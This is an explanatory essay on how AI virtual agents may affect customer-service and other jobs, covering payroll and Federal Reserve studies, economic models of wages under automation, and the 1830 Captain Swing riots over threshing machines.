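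Two American states have laws that reserve nursing titles for people. Oregon's law bars any "nonhuman entity" from using certain nursing titles (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2025). The governor signed it in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2748* (2025). Washington's law, *House Bill 2155* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), has applied since 11 June 2026. It covers "nurse", "registered nurse", "nurse practitioner" and similar titles, as well as any other words or signs that present software as a nurse.

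The Washington law passed by 87 votes to 8 in the House and 46 to 2 in the Senate. In *Sorry AI, you can’t call yourself a nurse* (2026), the Washington State Nurses Association explains that it chose such a limited goal because it wanted a proposal that few people would oppose, the legislative session was short, and the state had little money. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report*, supporters told legislators that patients deserve to know who is advising them and that nobody can hold AI accountable when something goes wrong.

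A hospital in either state could no longer introduce Louise to patients as a nurse. It could probably still use the same software under another name to explain medicines or ask about symptoms. The Washington law requires anyone who practises nursing to be a licensed human, but it leaves open whether a company whose agent makes follow-up calls is practising nursing.

Minimum staffing rules protect jobs more directly, if only people count towards the minimum, but they can still allow large cuts. Japan requires nursing homes to have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, but the average long-stay home in Eggleston and colleagues' survey had one for every 1.2. By headcount alone, such a home could lose more than half of its care staff without breaking the rule.

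## Whether lost service jobs have raised unemployment

If virtual agents replaced half of America's 2.8 million customer service representatives at an even pace over five years, about 23,300 people would lose their jobs each month. The number of them unemployed at any one time would be that figure multiplied by the average number of months they take to find other work. The last column of the table assumes a labour force of 170 million.

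| Time to find other work | Extra people unemployed | Rise in the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 93,000 | 0.05 points |
| 12 months | 280,000 | 0.16 points |
| Nobody finds work within the five years | 1.4 million | 0.82 points |

American employers have so far cut these jobs more slowly, by about 106,000 a year. Even if every cut had put someone out of work for a year, the unemployment rate would be only 0.06 percentage points higher. That is less than the smallest change the published rate can show, because the government rounds it to one decimal place.

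The first two rows assume that other employers create enough jobs for these workers. If they don't, a former call centre worker who gets a job in a shop takes it from another applicant, who stays unemployed, and the rise in unemployment is closer to the figure in the last row. Unemployment could rise further if people who lost their wages spend less. Still, if each displaced worker took four months to find work, AI would have to displace more than five million people a year to raise unemployment by one percentage point, and that is about twice the number of jobs in customer service.

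### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records give the most detailed picture of employment across occupations since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do. Customer service is in the most exposed group.

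They found no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and about 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore estimate that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

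Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. The share of young workers leaving their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay has changed at about the same rate in both. Employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks over to AI, and was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to improve their own work. In recent data on the use of Anthropic's model Claude, customer service is among the occupations where people hand over the most.

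Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates these results every month, shows that as of October 2026, employment of customer service representatives had declined noticeably in both the 22 to 25 and 26 to 30 age groups and grown at all older ages. The declines reach further up the age range than in most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern across occupations that employ few graduates, and suggest that experience protects workers without degrees less than those with them.

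Employment grew among older service workers in the payroll sample, but the official count shows that the occupation lost 11 per cent of its jobs in three years. The two differ partly because the sample leaves out part-timers and includes only firms that survived the whole period. Total employment at these firms grew twice as fast as on American payrolls in general. If few people quit, the older groups can also grow without any hiring, because workers age into them. Someone who was 29 in November 2022 had moved into the next age group by June 2026.

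### Reasons to doubt that AI caused the gap

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Iscenko and Curto Millet, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, suggest that this may explain the weak hiring of young workers. Any hiring slowdown would reduce the number of young workers especially quickly, because they age out of the group. Suppose a firm has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, spread evenly by age. In a year, 25 of them turn 26 and leave the group, and perhaps another 15 quit. The firm has to hire 40 people of that age to keep the group at 100. If it hires only 30, the group shrinks by a tenth. A group aged 41 to 49 also loses members to ageing, but it gains about as many when colleagues turn 41.

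This would reduce the number of young workers in every occupation, so it doesn't by itself explain why exposed occupations did worse. But exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people usually enter them at 22 or later. A warehouse can gain 22-year-olds as workers it hired at 19 get older, but an accounting firm can't.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a reasonable answer, having found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, though that group is small and its numbers fluctuate. Their estimate was almost unchanged when they allowed for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Ageing probably makes the young more sensitive to weak hiring but doesn't explain why hiring weakened most in exposed jobs.

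Earlier trends are a more difficult problem. Exposed occupations did unusually well at the start of the pandemic because people could do much of the work from home. By mid-2020, young people's employment in them had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. Relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, returning to its pre-pandemic level by late 2022 and then dropping about 17 points below it. A return to normal can explain only the first 13 points of the fall. But the decline began before ChatGPT, so something else must have started it, and that cause may still be having an effect.

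Adjusting for education weakens the result most. Without any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed group. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the relative fall was 9 points. In a second sample, the same adjustment reduced it from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

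If graduates are having trouble because the pandemic damaged their education, or because employers had hired too many of them, the smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But AI is also good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. If that is why graduates are having trouble, adjusting for education removes part of the effect it was supposed to isolate. The adjustment matters less for customer service, which seldom requires a degree. Among occupations with few graduates, employment of young people fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed.

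The ADP payroll sample may also exaggerate the national gap between the most and least exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, that gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.5 points to 1.1 points in the opposite direction. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree most on education, health and public administration. Some of the young people missing from the large, established firms in ADP's sample may have found work at firms outside it.

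Job postings provide separate evidence that AI has reduced demand for some workers. Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, compared occupations within the same industries in Texas. If AI could automate an extra 10 per cent of an occupation's tasks, that occupation had about 8 per cent fewer postings by early 2025 than it would otherwise have had. The reduction in total postings was much smaller, about 2.6 per cent in 2025. Firms can advertise less without hiring less, but the payroll data show a change in the same direction.

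AI therefore probably accounts for some of the weakness in young people's hiring, but it may not be the main cause. According to the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), the general fall in job openings explains more of the deterioration between April 2023 and December 2025 than any other factor it examined. Demand for AI-related jobs also explains a meaningful share, especially among new graduates.

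### What has happened to unemployment

Economists at three regional Federal Reserve banks have studied how exposed workers become unemployed and how they find work again. They agree that a rise in layoffs does not explain unemployment among these workers, but they disagree about the cause.

Kaymak (2026) of the Cleveland Fed found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, particularly among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs any faster than others.

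In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) of the Richmond Fed also found that job finding had slowed. They separated workers who are almost always employed from those who want steady work but lose jobs more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the monthly job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for the first group and 2 points for the second. In the Great Recession, it fell by 19 and 10 points, respectively. The recent decline was largest for workers in occupations exposed to AI and only modest for new entrants to the labour market.

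In the Dallas Fed's *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco found that unemployed people aged 20 to 24 from occupations highly exposed to AI were finding jobs at about the same rate as everyone else. But fewer young people were going straight from outside the labour force into an exposed job. The rate at which they did so within a month of entering the labour force had fallen by more than three percentage points since November 2023.

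The Richmond and Dallas findings on new entrants seem to contradict each other, but they cover different people. Richmond measured how quickly entrants who were already unemployed found work, while Dallas measured whether people who had just entered the labour force found a job at once or became unemployed. A school leaver who would once have found a call centre job immediately in June, but now finds one in August, would count as becoming unemployed in the Dallas figures, yet might find work as quickly as other unemployed entrants in Richmond's.

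The disagreement about people who are already unemployed is harder to resolve. The Dallas data end in September 2025, and Kaymak published more than a year later, so the problem may have grown. The banks also define exposure differently. Richmond used scores based on AI patents, taken from research that predates ChatGPT. These scores rank engineers and programmers highly but may not reflect what virtual agents can do in customer service.

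Estimates of the total effect on unemployment are small. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) attributes about half of the fall since mid-2023 in the rate at which unemployed people find work to workers in occupations less exposed to AI. Workers in more exposed occupations who usually have steady jobs account for at most a third, because few unemployed people belong to that group. Hiring has therefore weakened generally, for construction workers and care aides as well as for people whose work AI can do.

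Atkinson and Yamco calculated that the decline they found could have raised national unemployment by at most just under 0.1 percentage points. The share of young people in the labour force who worked in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4 to 15.5 per cent between November 2022 and September 2025. Young people are about 9 per cent of the labour force, so if all the workers missing from these occupations had become unemployed, the national rate would have risen by 9 per cent of 0.9 points.

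In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) arrived at a slightly larger number. They estimated the natural rate of unemployment, which is the rate when the economy is neither booming nor in a slump. They removed the effects of the business cycle from the rates at which different groups lose and find jobs, then calculated the unemployment rate that the remaining trends implied. It had risen by about 0.2 percentage points since language models came into use. A second method, based on how unequal people's chances of finding work had become, gave an increase of between 0.1 and 0.15 points.

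Ahn and Carollo stress that the estimate is very uncertain. It covers AI in every occupation, so the part due to virtual agents must be smaller. Workers with high exposure to AI are still less likely to be unemployed than other workers, because they lose their jobs less often. Their job-finding rate has also shown recent signs of recovery.

### Studies that found little or no effect

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. It was a good time to look for signs that AI was keeping people from getting their first jobs, since millions of people were using AI at work and a new class was graduating. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 rose in June, as it does every year, but did not spike. It also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without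 degrees.

Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not looked for one in the past month. This wider measure of unemployment was nearly two percentage points higher than the standard rate, but it showed no significant increase in 2026 either. The result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence about call centres, which mostly hire people without degrees. The comparison with other young workers would also miss any effect that harmed both groups equally.

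*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) links new claims for unemployment insurance to the AI exposure of the claimant's last occupation. The tracker shows no statewide surge in claims from exposed workers up to May 2026. Claims did rise among exposed workers with college degrees, in technology industries and in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the increase was sharp and lasting. By September, exposed workers were filing about 49,900 claims a month on a three-month average, down from 52,200.

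The rise in unemployment claims among Californian graduates suggests that some employers are laying people off as well as hiring fewer. But the rise tracks the technology industry, which had other reasons to cut jobs after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Claims are also a poor measure of weak hiring, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim. If a call centre stops recruiting school leavers, the number of claims usually won't rise.

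Yale University's Budget Lab found no "discernible disruption" in the American labour market as a whole 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to TechRepublic's *Study*. It also noted that new technologies have usually taken decades to disrupt work on a large scale. The finding dates from October 2025, before most of the past year's improvement in AI agents, so it provides little evidence about their effect since then.

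The best evidence from outside the United States comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, to official records of their pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reported that AI chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours, and ruled out average effects of more than about 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release. The records are far more complete than an American household survey. However, during the study period chatbots mostly helped support workers write replies, and few virtual agents could resolve a difficult customer request alone.

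These findings are consistent with the small numbers in the table at the start. An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points would be hard to detect in any of these studies, but none of them shows the rise of several points that some people fear.

### How weak hiring can hide from the unemployment rate

The unemployment rate depends only on the ratio of the separation rate to the job-finding rate, so it doesn't change if both fall by the same proportion. Both have been falling in the United States. If the separation rate fell from 1 to 0.9 per cent and the job-finding rate from 25 to 22.5 per cent, unemployment would stay at 3.8 per cent. The unemployment rate therefore can't be used to tell this "low-hire, low-fire" labour market from the earlier one, even though people with jobs are now less likely to lose them and people without jobs have to search for longer.

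How long people stay unemployed is a better indicator. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025. But in most age and education groups, people who have been looking for work for six months or more make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic.

Some people affected by weak hiring never become unemployed. A 19-year-old who can't get a call centre job might stay at college, look after a relative or take a worse-paid job in a café, and none of these would raise the unemployment rate.

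When people shut out of jobs exposed to AI become unemployed, they can be counted under the wrong occupation. Atkinson and Yamco explain that the official household survey records an unemployed person's last job, which may not be the kind of job they want. Someone who worked as a supermarket cashier while at school, trained for technical support and never found a job in it would be recorded as an unemployed cashier. AI could then raise recorded unemployment among cashiers without doing any of their work. In a study that compares unemployment by occupation, this person would count as evidence that AI exposure makes no difference.

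For these reasons, AI's effects are likely to appear in youth employment before they appear in the unemployment rate. But if AI destroyed jobs faster than people could find new ones, experienced workers would lose theirs too, and most of them would look for work and be counted as unemployed.

### What people lose when they lose a job

Losing a job can cost a worker far more than the wages missed during a few months of searching. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), followed people in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with an employer before losing their jobs in a mass layoff. Several years later, they were still earning about 25 per cent less than if they had kept their jobs. Many had found work long before then, but in jobs that paid less.

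Workers lose much more from a layoff when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter, in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), studied American men who had been with an employer for at least three years. Over the rest of their careers, a mass layoff cost these men 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. A full-time customer service representative on the median wage earns about $45,000 a year, so the same proportions would mean a loss of about $63,000 when unemployment is low and $125,000 when it is high.

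Most call centre workers would probably lose less than that. The largest losses fall on people who have spent years learning how one employer works, and few call centre workers stay that long, since 30 to 45 per cent leave each year. Employers have also made many of their cuts by not replacing people who left. Workers who made a career of the job are more at risk, as the older telephone operators were. The Richmond Fed also found that the chances of finding a new job have fallen most for workers with steady employment histories.

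### Who would have to move, and where they could go

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that 43.8 per cent of women and 32.4 per cent of men in the payroll sample work in the most exposed group of occupations. The next table gives the average yearly change in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 since November 2022.

| Occupations | Young women | Young men |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed group | 4.5% fall | 2.5% fall |
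| Least exposed group | 1.3% rise | 2.7% rise |

Young women did worse in both groups, so AI can't be the only reason for the difference. The lab attributes most of the AI-related gap to the kinds of jobs that men and women hold. Women hold roughly two-thirds of American customer service jobs, for example.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by about 21 per cent in the West and 13 per cent in the Northeast, but by only 9 per cent in the Midwest and 7 per cent in the South. The West also has the most technology companies, so its steeper losses are consistent with the Californian claims data. A Southern town where a call centre is the main office employer could still suffer badly, because its workers would have few other offices to apply to, and regional averages would not show it.

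Workers exposed to AI won't necessarily struggle to find another job. Ahn and Carollo cite research by Manning and Aguirre, who built an index of how well workers in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs. Many of the most exposed workers score well on it, including professionals, who tend to have savings and skills that other employers want. A call centre worker on $21.53 an hour is less likely to have either, so this finding may not apply to customer service.

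Care work is the obvious place for some of these workers to go, because it is growing, has many entry-level jobs, and includes physical work that virtual agents can't do. Among home health aides in the payroll sample, employment has grown faster for workers aged 22 to 25 than for any older group, the reverse of the pattern in customer service. Aide jobs are officially projected to increase by 847,300 by 2035, or about 85,000 a year, which is not far short of the 106,000 customer service jobs that have been lost each year.

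Similar numbers don't show that the same people are moving from one occupation to the other. In Revelio Labs' data on middle-income countries, half of the call centre workers who changed jobs went into other service, sales or office work, and care could account for only part of the rest. American aides earn a median of about $17 an hour, a fifth less than customer service representatives. Some call centre staff work from home, or have disabilities that rule out lifting people. Matching customer service wages would require raising aides' pay by about a quarter, and much of the money would have to come from the public budgets that fund care.

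## Whether evidence from earlier machines applies to agents that can be copied

The small effects on unemployment so far fit a long pattern. Economists have argued since at least 1821 about whether machines could leave workers worse off. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) points out that past forecasts were often right about particular occupations but wrong about the total demand for labour. Forecasters overlooked the jobs that customers create elsewhere by spending what they save from lower prices.

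The argument from history has three premises:

1. Earlier machines took over work that people did for a living.
2. Growing demand and new tasks then gave work to most of those people, or to the younger people who would have followed them.
3. Virtual agents resemble earlier machines in the respects that made this possible.

If all three premises are true, agents should not raise unemployment for long. The history of telephone operators and industrial robots mostly supports the premises about the past, although many older operators never worked again and American towns with many robots lost jobs overall. It is less clear that agents resemble earlier machines. They may spread faster, do more kinds of work, cost less to copy and also take over the new tasks.

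### Speed

AT&T took about 60 years to install automatic exchanges. Software can spread much faster, because nobody has to manufacture a new model or deliver it to each customer.

The faster an employer cuts jobs, the more workers it has to dismiss, because fewer have time to leave anyway. If 30 per cent of a call centre's workers leave each year, the employer can cut 80 per cent of the jobs in about four and a half years by not replacing them. To make the same cut in one year, it would have to dismiss 50 of every 100 workers.

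Most employers seem closer to the slow case. Gartner's two surveys found almost no change over a year in the share of customer service leaders who had cut staff because of AI, which rules out a sudden rush to cut staff. Each company still has to set up its own agent, and a better model removes only part of that work. The surveys cover only customer service, so they can't show how quickly employers in other fields are replacing people.

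### Range of tasks

Young women who could no longer become telephone operators could still become secretaries, because AT&T's switching equipment never became able to type letters. A machine that could do both jobs would have removed that option.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freelance computer work AI can do from start to finish. It includes 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video production and data analysis, nearly all taken from freelancers' past work. The AI receives the original brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

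The next table gives the best score on three dates. The July figure comes from iFeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, and the November figure from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Date | System | Projects done acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the increase came from better tools around the model. By July, a second agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. At the full $150, it would have cost three-quarters as much as the freelancer on the median project.

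The index leaves out physical work, teamwork and projects that involve talking with the client, so it doesn't measure customer service or care. But it does cover jobs that service workers might retrain for. A call centre worker who learns graphic design may now face competition from AI there too.

Freelance projects come with complete instructions, which makes them easier than many ordinary jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Physical work is still harder for AI, though it is also improving fast at this. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6 per cent for the previous version. Real nursing homes are much less predictable than simulations, so care jobs are likely to remain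 open to people for longer than office jobs.

### Copying and new tasks

A carmaker that wanted to double its welding robots had to buy more machines, but a company that has already set up an agent can double the number of copies by paying only for more computing. This affects pay as well as the number of jobs. Employers usually have to raise pay to get more of a skill that takes years to learn, but they have little reason to do so if they can start more copies of an agent instead.

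Copying would matter less if people could keep moving into new tasks. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do their next jobs. They argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills, and could therefore do many new jobs as they appeared. That would weaken the reinstatement effect, on which most of the hopeful historical evidence depends.

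The number of people employed in new tasks depends on how quickly the tasks appear and how long people keep them. If new tasks create 100,000 jobs a year and each job lasts 20 years before a machine takes it over, about two million people will have such jobs at any one time. If each job lasts two years, the number falls to 200,000. People will probably still be the first to do new tasks, because an agent works best with written procedures and a new task has none. But workers also need time to learn a new task, and few will train for long if the job lasts only two years.

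### Why a perfect substitute limits pay

If a machine does a task as well as a person, an employer who can use the machine will not pay the person more than the machine costs. An ordinary American service call takes about 14 minutes of paid time, so a worker handles about 4.3 calls an hour. If an agent could handle every call equally well for $1, an employer would pay a worker at most $4.30 an hour, compared with the present median wage of $21.53. That limit would rise to about $13 if the agent cost $3 a call, and to roughly the present wage if it cost $5.

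Today's agents are not perfect substitutes for people, because they pass many contacts to them, and the limit applies only to the contacts agents can finish. Workers can also leave for jobs that agents can't do, such as home care at about $17 an hour. A $4.30 limit in call centres would therefore cause workers to leave, but it would determine their future income only if machines could do every other job open to them just as cheaply.

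Even in that case, the direct result would be low pay. An employer might still hire a person for $4 an hour if the machine cost $4.30. Caselli and Manning assume that people will work for any wage above zero, so nobody in their model turns down a job because it pays badly. They accept, though, that employers might have no use for some kinds of worker even at a wage of zero. Real economies differ from the model in several ways that can turn low pay into unemployment:

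- **Wage floors.** An American employer can't legally pay most workers less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. If the work is worth $4.30, the employer will use the machine, and the worker has to find a job worth more.
- **Benefits and other income.** Some people will turn down a $4 job and keep looking for a better one if they can live on benefits, savings or a partner's wage.
- **Slow adjustment.** Workers need time to find other jobs, learn new skills or accept lower pay. If machines keep displacing people while this goes on, many will be searching at once.

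Under the unemployment formula, if the share of workers losing their jobs each month rose from 1 to 1.5 per cent and the average job search lengthened from four months to six, unemployment would settle at about 8.3 per cent instead of 3.8. In the United States, that would mean roughly 800,000 more job losses a month, far more than could come from customer service alone for long.

### What models predict for wages

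*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an early paper by Hanson, models an economy of many jobs, each of which makes the others more valuable. While computers are expensive, they do only a few jobs, and wages rise because the people doing the rest become more productive. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs. Eventually a machine worker costs no more than a human one, and from then on wages fall along with the price of computers. Hanson assumed that this price halves every two years, a rate at which wages would fall by 97 per cent in ten years.

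Meanwhile, the economy in Hanson's model grows by 45 per cent a year instead of 4.3. People who own a fixed share of its machines become rich, but wages may fall so far that people who have only their labour to sell can't earn enough to live on.

Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that wages can collapse even before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can. They describe a race between automation and the building of machines and other capital. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers, and enough machines to do the work of 300 people. If machines can do 50 of the tasks, each of those tasks gets the equivalent of six people, but each remaining task gets only two. Workers are scarcer than machines, so they are better paid. If machines can do 75 tasks, every task gets the equivalent of four people, and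 workers lose their advantage even though machines still can't do a quarter of the tasks.

If the economy had built enough machines to do the work of 900 people, workers would have kept their advantage until machines could do 90 tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore find that wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough and some tasks always remain for people, but that wages collapse if machines can eventually do every task.

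Caselli and Manning are more hopeful. In their simplest case, workers receive whatever is left after the economy has paid for materials and capital:

total wages = output − materials − (interest rate + depreciation rate) × capital.

Suppose output after materials is 100, with 30 going to capital and 70 to workers. A new technology raises output to 110 with the same workers and capital. If competition and a constant interest rate keep the payment to capital at 30, workers get 80. Employers may then buy more machines, but the payment for each extra machine only equals what it adds to output, so wages don't fall. In an economy with many goods, average wages rise as long as machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. They have usually become cheaper.

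This result covers the average wage, and Caselli and Manning accept that most workers could still lose. It also compares economies that have finished adjusting, so it leaves out the years of adjustment. It fails if the interest rate rises enough. If 45 went to capital in the example, workers would get only 65. Wages could also fall if companies gained the power to charge more, or if machines needed something in fixed supply, such as a rare metal, whose owners then took the gains.

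Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, applies similar reasoning to an economy where computers can do all work. In the long run, a worker whose skill computers also supply earns

wage = value of a unit of computing × computing needed to do the same work.

Workers in jobs that employers leave to people earn less than this, since employers would otherwise automate those jobs. Yet Restrepo finds that total wages are at least as high as before AGI. If 1,000 workers left the AGI economy and produced things the old way, they would together earn their old wages. If they had been earning less in the AGI economy, their departure would raise total output, which can't happen if the economy already uses everyone as productively as possible.

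The argument applies to workers as a group, so a call centre worker could still lose while a surgeon gained. It also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the 1,000 workers had to outbid data centres for land and electricity, they might not be able to go back to their old way of producing.

Hanson and Restrepo both tie pay to the cost of computing, but they disagree about what happens to that cost. In Restrepo's model, the value of computing eventually settles at a fixed level, so wages stop rising but don't vanish. Hanson assumes that computers keep getting cheaper and that doubling all inputs less than doubles output, as could happen if land were in fixed supply. An article from Epoch AI argues from diminishing returns that AGI could push wages below what people need to live. In a standard model where workers earn two-thirds of income, wages fall by half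 if AI increases the labour supply eightfold while buildings and equipment stay the same. Wages would recover if companies also increased buildings and equipment eightfold and nothing else was scarce.

### Reasons people might keep their jobs

Comparative advantage is the best-known argument that people would still have work. Even if machines were better at everything, they couldn't do everything at once, so people could do the tasks where the machines' lead was smallest. Suppose a computer can handle 100 calls or write 20 reports in an hour, while a person can handle four calls or write a tenth of a report. If a report sells for $5, the computer can earn $100 an hour by writing. Each call it takes costs $1 in lost reports, so an employer would pay a person up to $4 an hour to take four calls.

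The person has a job, but it pays badly. If companies add computers until a report sells for $1, an hour of the computer's work is worth $20 and an hour of the person's is worth 80 cents. Comparative advantage therefore gives a reason to expect that people will have work, but not that it will pay enough to live on.

A shortage of computing power would make replacing people more expensive, but it is more likely to protect jobs that need far more computing than a telephone call. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. By those estimates, the computers could match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But an agent doesn't need to reproduce a whole brain to answer a call, and the computing for a seven-minute call already costs as little as 35 cents.

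Restrepo calls some tasks bottlenecks, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless it gets more of them or pays ever more for them. Energy production and science are likely examples. People can earn a great deal from a bottleneck task while only they can do it. Restrepo argues that these high earnings encourage automation and that computers will eventually do all bottleneck work, which would make the earnings temporary.

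Restrepo lists customer support among the tasks that are not essential for growth, and suggests that people might keep such work because computing would be more useful elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that most human work would escape automation because it isn't important enough. However, pay would have to stay below the cost of computing. In American call centres, a virtual agent already costs less per call than a worker, so the argument offers workers there little reassurance.

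Finally, people may want other people to do certain work. In Hanson's model, wages can keep rising with the economy if human-only services hold a steady share of income, even one as small as 5 per cent. Restrepo doubts that the human touch is impossible to imitate, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI system gave better help. Customers on Taobao did rate chats lower when a virtual agent finished them without a human, but this preference protects jobs only if customers will pay for it. People are more likely to pay for human companionship or live performance than for a human to answer questions about a bill.

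### Gradual adjustment or a break

The historical record and most of the current data support economists who expect a gradual adjustment. Bessen doubts that automation will cause mass unemployment, and Yale's Budget Lab noted that new technologies have usually taken decades to disrupt work. Employers are still adopting agents slowly enough that they can make many cuts through attrition, and AI's estimated effect on American unemployment is at most a few tenths of a percentage point.

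The best argument against relying on evidence from earlier machines is that none of them could do as many kinds of work as agents can. If agents can also do the new jobs, past recoveries in employment are weak evidence, because they depended on work that machines couldn't do. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in little more than a year, less time than many workers would need to retrain.

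In Restrepo's model, automation can displace workers gradually or suddenly. If computing is scarce, employers automate each task only when they can afford to, and workers have time to move to other work. If computing is plentiful and automation is limited by software, employment in a task can fall as soon as the software works. Pay can also drop suddenly once machines can do the last task a worker knows how to do. Call centres are currently somewhere in between, because computing is cheap enough to use but each company still needs time to set up its agents.

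A gradual adjustment could still take a very long time. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) model robots that compete closely with workers, and find that real wages fall at first and eventually rise. They warn that the rise can easily take generations to come. If it does, a worker who is 45 when wages begin to fall will probably retire before they rise.

Forecasts of fast growth don't all imply that people will run out of work. The most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has GDP 32 per cent higher by 2030. In every scenario, employment moves from office and other knowledge work towards other occupations, where wages grow faster than they would without AI. This would help former call centre workers who can do physical work, unless robots improve quickly enough to take those jobs too.

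We can't settle the argument with good employment figures today, because wages also rise for a long time before they fall in Hanson's model. The pay of people who leave exposed jobs is a better early sign, and many of the call centre workers in Revelio Labs' data moved to jobs that paid less.

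## Whether job losses from automation lead to civil unrest

Nobody has so far traced a riot to virtual agents. Call centre workers in Italy have gone on strike partly because of AI, and American nurses have raised it in contract talks, but these are ordinary labour disputes. Whether anything worse could follow depends on what counts as unrest. Riots can start among people who have no union and no vote. Only people who still have jobs can strike, but voters can cast a protest vote or support new regulation without gathering in a crowd or joining an organisation.

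### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

The best evidence that automation can cause riots comes from English farms, where labourers earned up to half their winter income from threshing, which means beating grain loose from its husks. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army ended these "Captain Swing" riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

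Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with machines and 13.6 per cent of those without. This comparison could understate or overstate the machines' effect on unrest, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, and parishes with machines may have differed in other ways.

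Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the effect of machines on riots. Heavy clay was hard to work in Britain, so farmers on it grew less wheat, the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to how inclined their labourers were to riot, and before 1830 they had seen about as much unrest as parishes with light soil. Parishes with only heavy soil had, on average, 0.037 fewer recorded machines and 0.206 fewer riots than parishes with no heavy soil. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives 5.6 more riots per machine, or about 6.5 after adjusting for population and other differences.

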